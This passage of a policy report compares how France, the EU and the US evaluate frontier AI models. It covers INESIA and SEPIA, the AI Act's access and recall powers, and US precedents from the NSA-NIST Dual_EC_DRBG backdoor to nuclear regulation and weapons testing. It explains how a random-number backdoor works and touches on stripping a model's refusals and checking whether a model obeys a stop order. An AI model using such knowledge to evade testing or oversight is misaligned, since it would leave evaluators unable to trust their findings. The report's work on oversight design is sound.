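| LNE | Metrology and testing laboratory | Takes part in SEPIA; has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems |
| PEReN | Government unit of experts on digital platforms | Works with ANSSI on testing detectors of AI-made text, images, sound and video |

LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) gives the figure for Inria, and LNE (2025) reports its own. LNE's evaluations go back more than 15 years and include robots and image processing, so most of them probably had nothing to do with frontier models.

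ANSSI protects networks but, unlike the NSA and GCHQ, doesn't break into foreign ones. France gives that job to its armed forces and foreign intelligence service. ANSSI therefore has less reason to want a model that is good at attacking. The Directorate General for Enterprise has a different conflict of interest. If INESIA found that a French company's model was dangerous, the directorate would have to consider the company's sales as well as the danger.

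### Plans and publications

INESIA adopted its first detailed roadmap about a year after its launch, with 11 projects for 2026 and 2027. Some will help others to test, by supplying evaluation tools to the national regulators that enforce the EU's AI law. France has at least 16 of these regulators. In other projects, which concern frontier models more directly, INESIA wants to study the risks of AI agents, compare ways of reducing large-scale risks, and build test datasets.

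According to LeMagIT, France wanted this capacity because people generally had to rely on developers' claims about their own models for the gravest dangers, such as hacking and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This account was somewhat unfair to the British institute, which had already published results on hacking. But France had no comparable results of its own, and the roadmap gave no public dates for the most important work.

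Of these projects, SEPIA has the clearest method. ANSSI and its partners first list known attacks on AI products and the remedies for them, then develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a product. Outside auditors, whom ANSSI would probably certify, are to carry out the tests. Buyers will be able to learn from the results whether someone can attack an AI product, but the results may not show the public whether a model can help someone attack a hospital.

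In August 2026 ANSSI was looking for a contractor to check SEPIA's approach to its future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). The search for an outside opinion is reassuring, but it also suggests that much of the testing had yet to begin.

The members had published some work on AI security by then. For the February 2025 summit, ANSSI produced an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems. Inria, LNE, PEReN, the French data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 international partners co-signed it. ANSSI (2025) also published lessons from an exercise that simulated a cyberattack on AI systems. Both publications are about protecting AI, and neither reports a test of a named frontier model like those UK AISI publishes.

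France has since promised more openness. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron secured the Paris Call, a declaration whose signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan listed six governments that signed: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Britain and Japan took part in the talks but weren't on its list, and no official EU representative took part.

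OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, signed too. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak. That seems right, since a pledge to publish "non-sensitive" results is easy to keep if the tester decides what is sensitive. Still, if no French results appear in the repository, Macron will find it harder to explain why.

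### Who advises French buyers

Another office has tested the AI that most French civil servants will use. The government began giving all of them a chatbot called L'Assistant in June 2026, after a ten-month trial with 10,000 staff. It runs on technology from Mistral and the French cloud company Outscale, according to Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l’État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l’intelligence artificielle*.

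The directorate responsible for modernising public services managed the evaluation. Contrepoints' *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, a critical article on an opinion site, gives some of its results: 75% of the staff found L'Assistant useful for their work, but 57% thought that other generative AI tools met their needs better. The government can learn from a survey like this whether staff will use a chatbot, but not how often they will miss its mistakes.

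None of the INESIA projects that LeMagIT described involves advising the state on purchases or approving models for military use. However, the defence ministry's AI agency takes part in SEPIA, and its staff can use the methods they help to develop when they test military products.

The defence ministry has good reason to keep the results to itself. In June 2026 it declared defence AI an "essential security interest" (Ministère des Armées, *L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). The phrase resembles one in the EU's treaties, which let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm the essential interests of its security. France could use that provision if the Commission asked how well French military AI worked.

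### The AI Act, from exclusion to recall

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the general engine, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a system is a product built with it.

Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security. It also doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is an army or a private contractor.

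**Article 55** sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is public, unlike the NSA's. The European Commission can change it, and can also add models below it to the group based on their capabilities or number of users.

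The developer of such a model makes the first judgement about its safety. It must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses, and keep a record of the tests. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It can follow an EU code of practice to show that it complies.

The European Commission's ***Article 92***, in the version in force since July 2026, lets the Commission check that judgement through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The office may evaluate a model to investigate whether its developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has already obtained aren't enough. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it first consults a board of member states' representatives.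 The Commission may then demand access, but must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with certain duties or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may instead negotiate commitments with the developer and make them binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores the Commission's demands risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

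The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the Commission's powers began, sets out the details of access. The Commission may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer's engineers can't see the tests. This could help prevent the developer from learning the questions in a secret test, provided that the Commission has testers who know the secrets.

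It is unclear how early the Commission can step in. The Act mostly exempts the development and testing of models before they reach the market, so the AI Office probably could not demand access to a model months before release, as American officials ask developers to give. But the July regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on a first look that a developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A developer might argue that only the Act could grant this power, and that the Commission gave it to itself in procedural rules.

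### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's power to evaluate models began on August 2, 2026, according to *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It is unclear whether the Commission had used this power by late November. Outsiders might not find out quickly, because Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce a demand for access or publish the results.

Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was certainly testing models that autumn. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that ENISA was studying how well Mistral's models could find, repair and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos in September, five months after announcing the model. The Commission had gained the power to demand access about a month earlier, which may have encouraged Anthropic, but ECO doesn't suggest that the Commission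 used it.

The delay shows why the EU wanted the power. In the spring, European officials had to wait for an American company to show them a model that could attack their networks. However, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, and a developer could try to avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe. The Commission's power to recall a model from the European market also does little to stop a criminal who uses it from outside Europe.

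### One model, two customers

Suppose a company trains a model called Curlew with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold. It sells Curlew to the public across the EU. It also sells a special edition, Curlew Defence, only to a defence ministry. The public version refuses 95 of 100 requests to write attack code, and the ministry's edition refuses five.

| Test or duty | Curlew | Curlew Defence |
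|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety evaluation | Compulsory under Article 55 | Only if the ministry's contract or national law requires it |
| Reports of serious incidents | To the AI Office | To the ministry, on terms it negotiates |
| Evaluation by the Commission | Possible under Article 92 | Outside the Act, if the exclusion applies |
| Test of fitness for a military task | None | The ministry's own |
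| Power to stop its use | The Commission can withdraw it from the market | The ministry can stop using it |

The Commission may learn more about Curlew Defence than the table suggests. If it gets the weights of the public version, its testers can remove the model's refusals and measure its underlying skill. If the model then completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, Curlew Defence, the ministry's edition, would probably complete about as many as first delivered by the same developer.

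The ministry then trains its edition further on software flaws that only its intelligence service knows about, and the score rises to 60. The AI Office won't know about the higher score, or whether the ministry checked how well the edition obeys an order to stop. If thieves steal Curlew Defence, the public will face a more dangerous model than the one European testers examined.

A change of user can bring the edition back under the Act. If the ministry lends it to a civilian rescue service to plan evacuations during a flood, that use is no longer exclusively military, and the rescue service has to make sure the system complies. If the ministry instead subscribes to the public Curlew, the developer keeps all its duties for the model, but the Act does not cover soldiers' use of it.

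The drafting leaves one more uncertainty, which the drafters could have settled by adding one word. Article 2(3) excludes military *systems*, but the duties in Article 55 apply to *models*. A lawyer could argue that a general-purpose model sold only to an army is still a model on the EU market, so the developer must evaluate it. The ministry would answer that the Act doesn't affect its country's powers over national security, and would probably win.

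### Why the EU left the gap

The legal argument for the exclusion is that member states never gave the EU this power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so a law about products can't give the Commission a right to inspect armies.

There are also practical arguments for keeping military AI outside the Act. If it were covered, a defence ministry would have to show officials from 26 other countries what its AI can do and, more worryingly, can't do. Voters can punish a national government for a military failure, but they have no comparable power over the Commission. The Act's preamble adds that international law, which already governs the use of force, is a better framework for military AI.

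These are strong reasons for keeping the Commission away from decisions about targets or secret operations. They are weaker where a military model could harm people outside the ministry that bought it, as Curlew Defence could if someone stole it. They are also reasons against testing by the EU, not against requiring tests at all. Member states can pass their own laws on testing military AI, but the Act doesn't require them to.

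The exclusion also depends on the purpose of a sale or use, which the ministry and its supplier are best placed to describe. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. The campaign group Privacy International had brought the case, which concerned duties over phone and internet data that governments had imposed on private telecoms companies. The ruling might help someone challenge a false claim that a product is military, but it's less useful against genuine military sales, which the AI Act expressly excludes.

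### Independence, secrets and courts

Neither arrangement is independent of politicians. Two government offices steer INESIA, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes AI in Europe. The Commission's rules on outside experts are stricter. Before appointing one to evaluate a model, it must look at the expert's ties to developers, including any contracts in the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to the choice. These rules protect the evaluation from the developer's influence but not the Commission's. Even if an independent expert reported honestly, commissioners could still go easy on Mistral, or hard on an American company during a trade dispute.

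The AI Office doesn't buy military AI and has no spies who might want to use a model, so it has less reason than a defence ministry to excuse a dangerous result. The French government, by contrast, has built its own chatbot on Mistral's technology, and its business directorate helps steer the testers.

France is much better placed when a test requires secret information. The secretariat links INESIA's steering group to the officials who coordinate national security, and ANSSI works with the intelligence services. France is also the only EU country with nuclear weapons. To check whether a model had worked out a real nuclear weapon design, the AI Office would need help from France or from a nuclear power outside the EU, and the AI Act's national security exclusion leaves France free to refuse. Even if France agreed, the Commission would have to decide how far to trust the French government's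 assessment of Mistral, a French company.

The EU's advantage is greatest in court. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file, though the Commission may withhold its internal papers and, in exceptional cases, other documents. The developer can then challenge a fine in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic had none of these opportunities before the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

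An appeal may be decided too late to help a developer much. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a developer whose model is off the market would have to ask the judges to suspend it temporarily. By the time they ruled on the appeal itself, the developer might have replaced the model twice.

In France a developer has less to appeal against, because INESIA only advises. If the defence ministry rejected a model after a secret test, the developer could challenge the purchasing decision in a French court, but the judges would have to ask the ministry to declassify the test before they could read it. An advisory commission would give its opinion, and the ministry would decide.

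## Earlier US cases: cryptography standards, nuclear power and weapons testing

Congress has dealt before with agencies that had a stake in the results of their own tests or advice. It gave responsibility for computer security standards to a civilian body because the NSA, which knew most about the subject, also broke codes. It took responsibility for nuclear safety away from a commission that also promoted nuclear power. It created an office to check the armed services' tests of weapons they wanted to buy.

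### Civilian standards with NSA advice

In 1984 a directive from President Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of the security of all US information systems and cut out the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* page quotes the memo, which a privacy group obtained.

Congress reversed much of this in the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988). It made the Bureau responsible for security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines where it judged them suitable. The secretary of commerce could make a standard compulsory. Only the president could overrule the secretary, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice when doing so.

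A hidden weakness in a popular standard would help the NSA read foreign communications. People had suspected the agency of planting such weaknesses since the 1970s, when it advised on the government's Data Encryption Standard. The standard's key had 56 bits, compared with 128 in the IBM cipher it came from, and each bit removed halves the number of keys a codebreaker has to try. The NSA was also involved in unexplained changes to the cipher's internal tables. Academics later discovered a new kind of attack and realised that those changes protected against it. The agency had apparently weakened the standard with the shorter key and strengthened it with the new tables, but outsiders at the time couldn't tell which change had which effect.

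In March 1989 the NSA's director and NIST's acting director signed a memorandum on how their agencies would work together, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. It set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could appeal to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and the dispute could then go to the president, with nobody allowed to act in the meantime.

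An official of the congressional auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, objected within weeks. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that the NSA appeared to have gained more than the advisory role Congress intended. Socolar added that a president might now block a standard before the secretary of commerce had issued it, and Congress would then receive no notice. NIST answered that the clause covered only early research projects. Socolar replied that the NSA could still hold up work that NIST thought worthwhile.

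### How the generator could be predictable

The arrangement failed most clearly with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Encryption software makes its secret keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, keeps a secret number called its state and uses two public constants, P and Q. At each step it combines the state with Q to make the output, and with P to make the next state. The calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so an eavesdropper who sees the output can't recover the state. But someone who chooses the constants can compute P by multiplying Q by a secret number, then use that number to work out the next state from any output.

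The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, which has its own form of arithmetic. A toy version works in much the same way with ordinary numbers, where every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The designer picks Q = 5 and the secret number 3. P is 5³, or 125, which leaves a remainder of 10.
2. A user's generator has the state 7. Its output is 5⁷, which leaves 17. Its next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14.
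3. The designer sees the 17 and calculates 17³, which leaves 14. He now knows the next state, and can predict everything the generator will produce from then on.

The trick works because raising 5 to the power of 7 and then 3 gives the same answer as doing it in the other order. Anyone could find the 3 in this example by trial and error, but in the real generator the secret number can be more than 70 digits long. The generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so the designer has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

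### How it became a standard

The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to X9, an industry standards committee in which NIST also took part, and NIST included it in its own standard in 2006. Researchers had already pointed out in 2005 that whoever chose P and Q could have a backdoor, and others had shown in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. NIST could have removed the bias by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the backdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the change wasn't needed, and NIST accepted that.

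NIST added a procedure for generating other constants, but it recommended the NSA's constants, and products had to include them to get NIST's certification. Its staff later explained that the Pentagon was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a backdoor unlikely. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier raised the problem in *Wired* in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and therefore had no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

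In 2013 news organisations claimed, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor into the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*). NIST advised against using it within days and withdrew its support in April 2014. More than 50 certified products had included the algorithm, although FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that long-standing suspicion had kept it from wide use.

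NIST also asked its outside advisers to investigate. They recruited seven experts, among them the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and published the results in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014).

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever chooses P and Q can predict the output | Mathematical proof |
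| The NSA supplied the recommended P and Q, and NIST knew of the risk | NIST's records and its staff's account to the experts |
| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Leaked documents, which one of the experts still called unconfirmed in 2014 |
| The NSA kept the secret number that links P and Q | Inference from the other evidence |
| NIST knowingly accepted a trapdoor | None; the experts who discussed NIST's motives thought it had acted in good faith |

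Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. That seems right, since the agency had the motive and opportunity, and argued against a change that would have closed it. But nobody has published the secret number, and the NSA could in principle have chosen the constants honestly and opposed the change for bad reasons.

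### Why the law wasn't enough

NIST had the legal power to reject Dual_EC_DRBG, but it lacked the knowledge to do so with confidence because nobody on its staff at the time was an expert in elliptic curves. Its few cryptographers spent their limited time on the parts of the standard they understood better and deferred to the NSA on the rest. Felten reported that a NIST employee described the mistake well, saying that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

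NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended in July 2014 that NIST hire more specialists, bring in more outside experts and develop standards through open competitions where possible. NIST could still take the NSA's advice, but it "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee also told NIST's managers to ask for changes to the legal duty to consult the NSA if that duty hindered good standards. Cerf went further and wrote that the NSA must not have any veto over NIST. Felten wanted standards that leave no room for a trapdoor, for example by having officials pick the constants at random in a public ceremony.

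The review had to wait because NIST could not show the experts its correspondence with the NSA until the agency had reviewed it, and NIST could only ask the NSA to hurry. Nobody from the NSA attended the experts' meeting at NIST. NIST promised to name the NSA in future wherever the agency had contributed to a standard, which it had not always done.

The part of the process that worked was NIST's publication of the algorithm. It let people with no access to secrets prove that a trapdoor was possible, and many cryptographers avoided the algorithm for that reason. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model or a classified benchmark in this way. Even someone who has a model's weights can't use them to prove that it is safe, as a mathematician can sometimes prove things about a cipher. Felten's remedy doesn't carry over well either, because developers have no way to design a model that rules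 out dangerous abilities.

NIST's formal position is also weaker now. Under the 1987 Act, NIST made the decisions and the NSA advised, whereas Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide, without consulting NIST, which AI models are covered.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission made America's nuclear weapons and controlled its nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The commission put its safety regulators under a separate director in 1961, but they and the staff who promoted reactors still answered to the same commissioners.

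The regulators also depended on the promoters for research. The division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety experiments, and its head was more interested in the new breeder reactor than in the ordinary reactors companies were building. In small-scale tests around 1971, emergency cooling water unexpectedly failed to reach the simulated reactor core. At long public hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling.

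The commission had also withheld unfavorable safety findings. In the mid-1960s its scientists updated a study of the worst accident a large reactor might have, and one of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. The commission didn't release the work until 1973. The estimate needed careful explanation because it assumed a very unlikely accident. Withholding it made critics doubt the commission's other statements.

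Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, took over research, promotion and weapons. Safety was only one reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, the White House wanted an agency to develop energy of every kind, and reactor licensing didn't fit there. Many in the industry also thought the public would trust a separate regulator more.

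Congress gave the NRC its own research office, which dealt with one of the old commission's worst faults. The NRC has five commissioners who serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can refuse a licence, fine an operator or shut a reactor down.

### What the nuclear split didn't cure

The NRC started with the old commission's regulatory staff. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The NRC knew about it but hadn't made sure that other operators learned from it. Later in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, and that the agency was more concerned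 with licensing plants than with making sure they ran safely.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave critics another example in 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman denied this. By then the agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but a regulator that deals with the same few companies for decades can come to see their problems as its own. Fees from the companies it regulates have also paid for most of the NRC's budget since the early 1990s.

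Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that the NRC is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity, so it has a strong incentive to delay. Congress partly accepted this in 2024, when it told the agency to mention the benefits of nuclear power in its mission statement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Neither group of critics has much reason to want the old commission back, but both have a point that separating regulation from promotion does not solve every problem.

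The nuclear case is the closest parallel to the US civilian testing centre's double duty to test models and support American technology. The comparison is weaker on powers. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, so the NRC could act on its findings, but the centre does not license AI models. Inspectors can also visit a reactor in the same place for 40 years, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within a year or be on thousands of computers around the world.

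### The weapons testing office

Until the 1980s the armed services largely judged for themselves whether their new weapons worked. Congress stepped in because the services weren't testing weapons adequately and Congress wasn't getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The best-known failure was the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

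The services still run most of the tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests and writes its own assessment. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the officials who run weapons programmes, whose careers may depend on getting a weapon into production. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The director must also send Congress a yearly report, such as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If the report is classified or restricted, the director must supply an open version at the same time.

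The office showed its value early, with the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. After tests in 1985, the office's first director, John Krings, reported that the gun didn't protect troops adequately in simulated combat. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after it had cost about $1.8 billion. The office wasn't solely responsible, because journalists and members of Congress had been criticising the gun for years. But an independent report made it much harder for the Army to argue that the problems were minor.

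DOT&E has no veto, so its reports can also change very little. The office found serious shortcomings in the F-35 fighter a month before the Pentagon approved full production in 2024, according to Defense Daily. The public learned the details from a redacted copy that a watchdog group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The officials who approved production had been told about the shortcomings, but they may have had good reasons to go ahead, since the Pentagon had already bought many of the aircraft and had no quick replacement.

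### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work and work the law didn't require, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support.

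The congressional auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor had managed the data. By January 2026 the testing office had 45 authorised civilian positions, still about a third of the old number.

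GAO found that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The cuts caused only part of this drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. A faster route for buying weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, is more worrying. Only 15 of its roughly 110 programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, and staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) stresses that the auditors identified a risk, not a case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

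Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious counterargument, because a soldier who waits ten years for a perfect weapon has to fight with an old one in the meantime. But commanders can only judge whether that trade is worth making if they know what is wrong with the new weapon, and it is DOT&E's job to tell them.

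On July 30, 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only people with a military access card can use, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That could well be true of future reports, but it's a poor reason to hide old ones, which any competent foreign intelligence service will have saved already. POGO, the watchdog group that obtained the F-35 report, found on August 17 that the files were still on the public website and only the links to them had been removed.

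Congress had tried to protect the office. In its defence law for 2026, it told the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job, and it separately asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, which was overdue in May. In August Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that the audit showed he wasn't meeting the law's funding requirement. They also complained that the office had lost the senior civilians who could deal on more equal terms with the generals running weapons programmes.

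The office was designed to be independent of the military services, and for about 40 years that mostly worked. But it always depended on the defence secretary, who controls its staff and budget request and could therefore weaken it without changing its findings or breaking its formal link to Congress.

DOT&E is a useful precedent for judging AI that the military buys, but less useful for judging whether a model endangers the public. It evaluates whether a weapon works for the troops who will use it, not what others could do with it. Its yearly reports suit weapons, which change slowly, but a developer may replace an AI model before the report on it comes out. The office also has the most authority over large, formal weapons programmes, while the Pentagon has bought many of its advanced models through flexible prototype agreements.

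## The case for separation, the objections and the proposed reforms

Some people want responsibility for AI models to be divided, as Congress divided it for nuclear power and weapons testing, because the NSA both decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers and has uses for them. Others would give the NSA more power. Lawmakers had introduced bills of both kinds by December 1, 2026, but none had become law.

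### The argument

1. An agency that wants to use a model gains from seeing it early, while most of the harm a dangerous model might do would fall on other people.
2. Officials with a stake in a result tend to judge it in their own favour, often without noticing.
3. When the tests are secret, hardly anyone outside the agency can find its mistakes.
4. Therefore another body should set the threshold, or at least check how the agency applies it.

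The first premise is only partly true of the NSA. The agency also defends government networks, so a model that helped foreign hackers would hurt it too. The premise fits a combat unit or a Pentagon buyer better. The third premise has an exception. The intelligence committees in Congress can ask to see the tests, though they would need their own experts to understand them.

The argument does not need the second premise, because honest mistakes are enough to make the lack of an independent check a problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch an error.

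*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from the idea that a risk threshold is a value judgement. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis after working on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure risks, and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

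Khlaaf and West mainly criticise AI companies and safety organisations that choose their own thresholds, but their reasoning applies equally to an intelligence agency. The NSA can measure how many working exploits a model writes, but the acceptable number depends on how much risk the public will accept in return for a better tool, and the NSA has no special knowledge of that.

None of this proves that another body would do better, and most of the objections are about exactly that.

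### A calculation, for illustration

Officials who agree on the evidence can still reach different decisions if they bear different shares of the losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a release causes a loss of 1, in delayed products and repairs, and that the harm causes a loss of 100 if it happens. If *p* is the probability of harm, releasing the model has an expected loss of 100*p*. An official who bears all the losses holds the model when 100*p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 1%. An official who bears the whole loss from waiting but only a tenth of the harm expects to lose 10*p* from a release, and so holds the model only when *p* exceeds 10%.

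If testers put the chance of harm at 5%, the expected harm is 5, five times the loss from waiting. The second official counts only 0.5 of that 5, which is less than the loss from waiting, so he allows the model's release even though he may have understood the test results perfectly.

The second official's threshold is ten times the first's, however large the harm is. If the size of the harm were 10,000, the first official would hold the model when the probability of harm exceeded 0.01%, and the second when it exceeded 0.1%. But the answer also depends on who bears the burden of the delay.

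| Who decides | Share of the cost of waiting | Share of the harm | Holds the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears every cost | All | All | 1% |
| A unit that can't use the model until its release | All | One-tenth | 10% |
| An agency that already has the model | One-hundredth | One-tenth | 0.1% |

The agency in the last row resembles the NSA during a review, when the NSA has a model that the public is waiting for. Such an agency might lose very little if the public waited longer, and could even gain from having the model to itself. It would then hold back models that the public would be better off having. The NSA can't legally block a release under the order, but it can give advice and put pressure on a developer. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to expect bad decisions, but those decisions could be either too lax or too strict. Developers who fear delay have as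 much reason to want a check on the NSA as people who fear hackers do.

Real officials are less selfish than these, and they worry about blame. A civilian regulator may lean towards delay, as supporters of nuclear power say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Moving the decision to a separate body may replace one bias with another. Separation can still help if each body has to give reasons that the other can examine.

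### Separate institutions, separate staff or outside checks

"Separation" can mean several things, and the objections don't hit all of them equally hard.

Congress could create or choose a separate institution to set the threshold. One objection is that the NSA has the experts and the classified information. A body that can't read the classified test has to trust the agency's results, much as NIST trusted the agency when it approved a random number generator that nobody on its own staff was qualified to judge. This is a good reason to leave the hardest testing with the NSA, but a weaker reason to let it set the threshold. A civilian body with a few cleared specialists could decide which kinds of attack matter and how much skill is too much, while the NSA ran the tests.

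A civilian institution can also fall under the influence of industry or politicians. The US centre lost a director and stopped publishing reports under White House pressure in 2026. In *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Independent en Español's translation of an AP report, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that such bodies could bring in experts without party loyalties. Congress can give these bodies some legal protection, with fixed terms for directors and a duty to report directly to Congress. Such protections have limits, since Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner who had a fixed term. But the NSA's director serves the same president, so the risk of political pressure is hardly a reason to prefer the NSA.

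**Separating staff within one institution** would be quicker. The NSA could put its model testers under a different deputy from its hackers, and keep a model's scores from the hackers until the director had decided. Both groups could use the same secure computers and secret answers. This is attractive because experts are scarce, and agencies competing for the same few people would struggle to staff two complete testing centres. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that in November 2026 Vince Fong, a Republican congressman, proposed a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into the cybersecurity agency CISA.

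Both groups would still answer to one director, however, as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators and promoters answered to the same commissioners. Separate staff are worth having because they cost little, but they don't give anyone outside the agency a reason to trust it.

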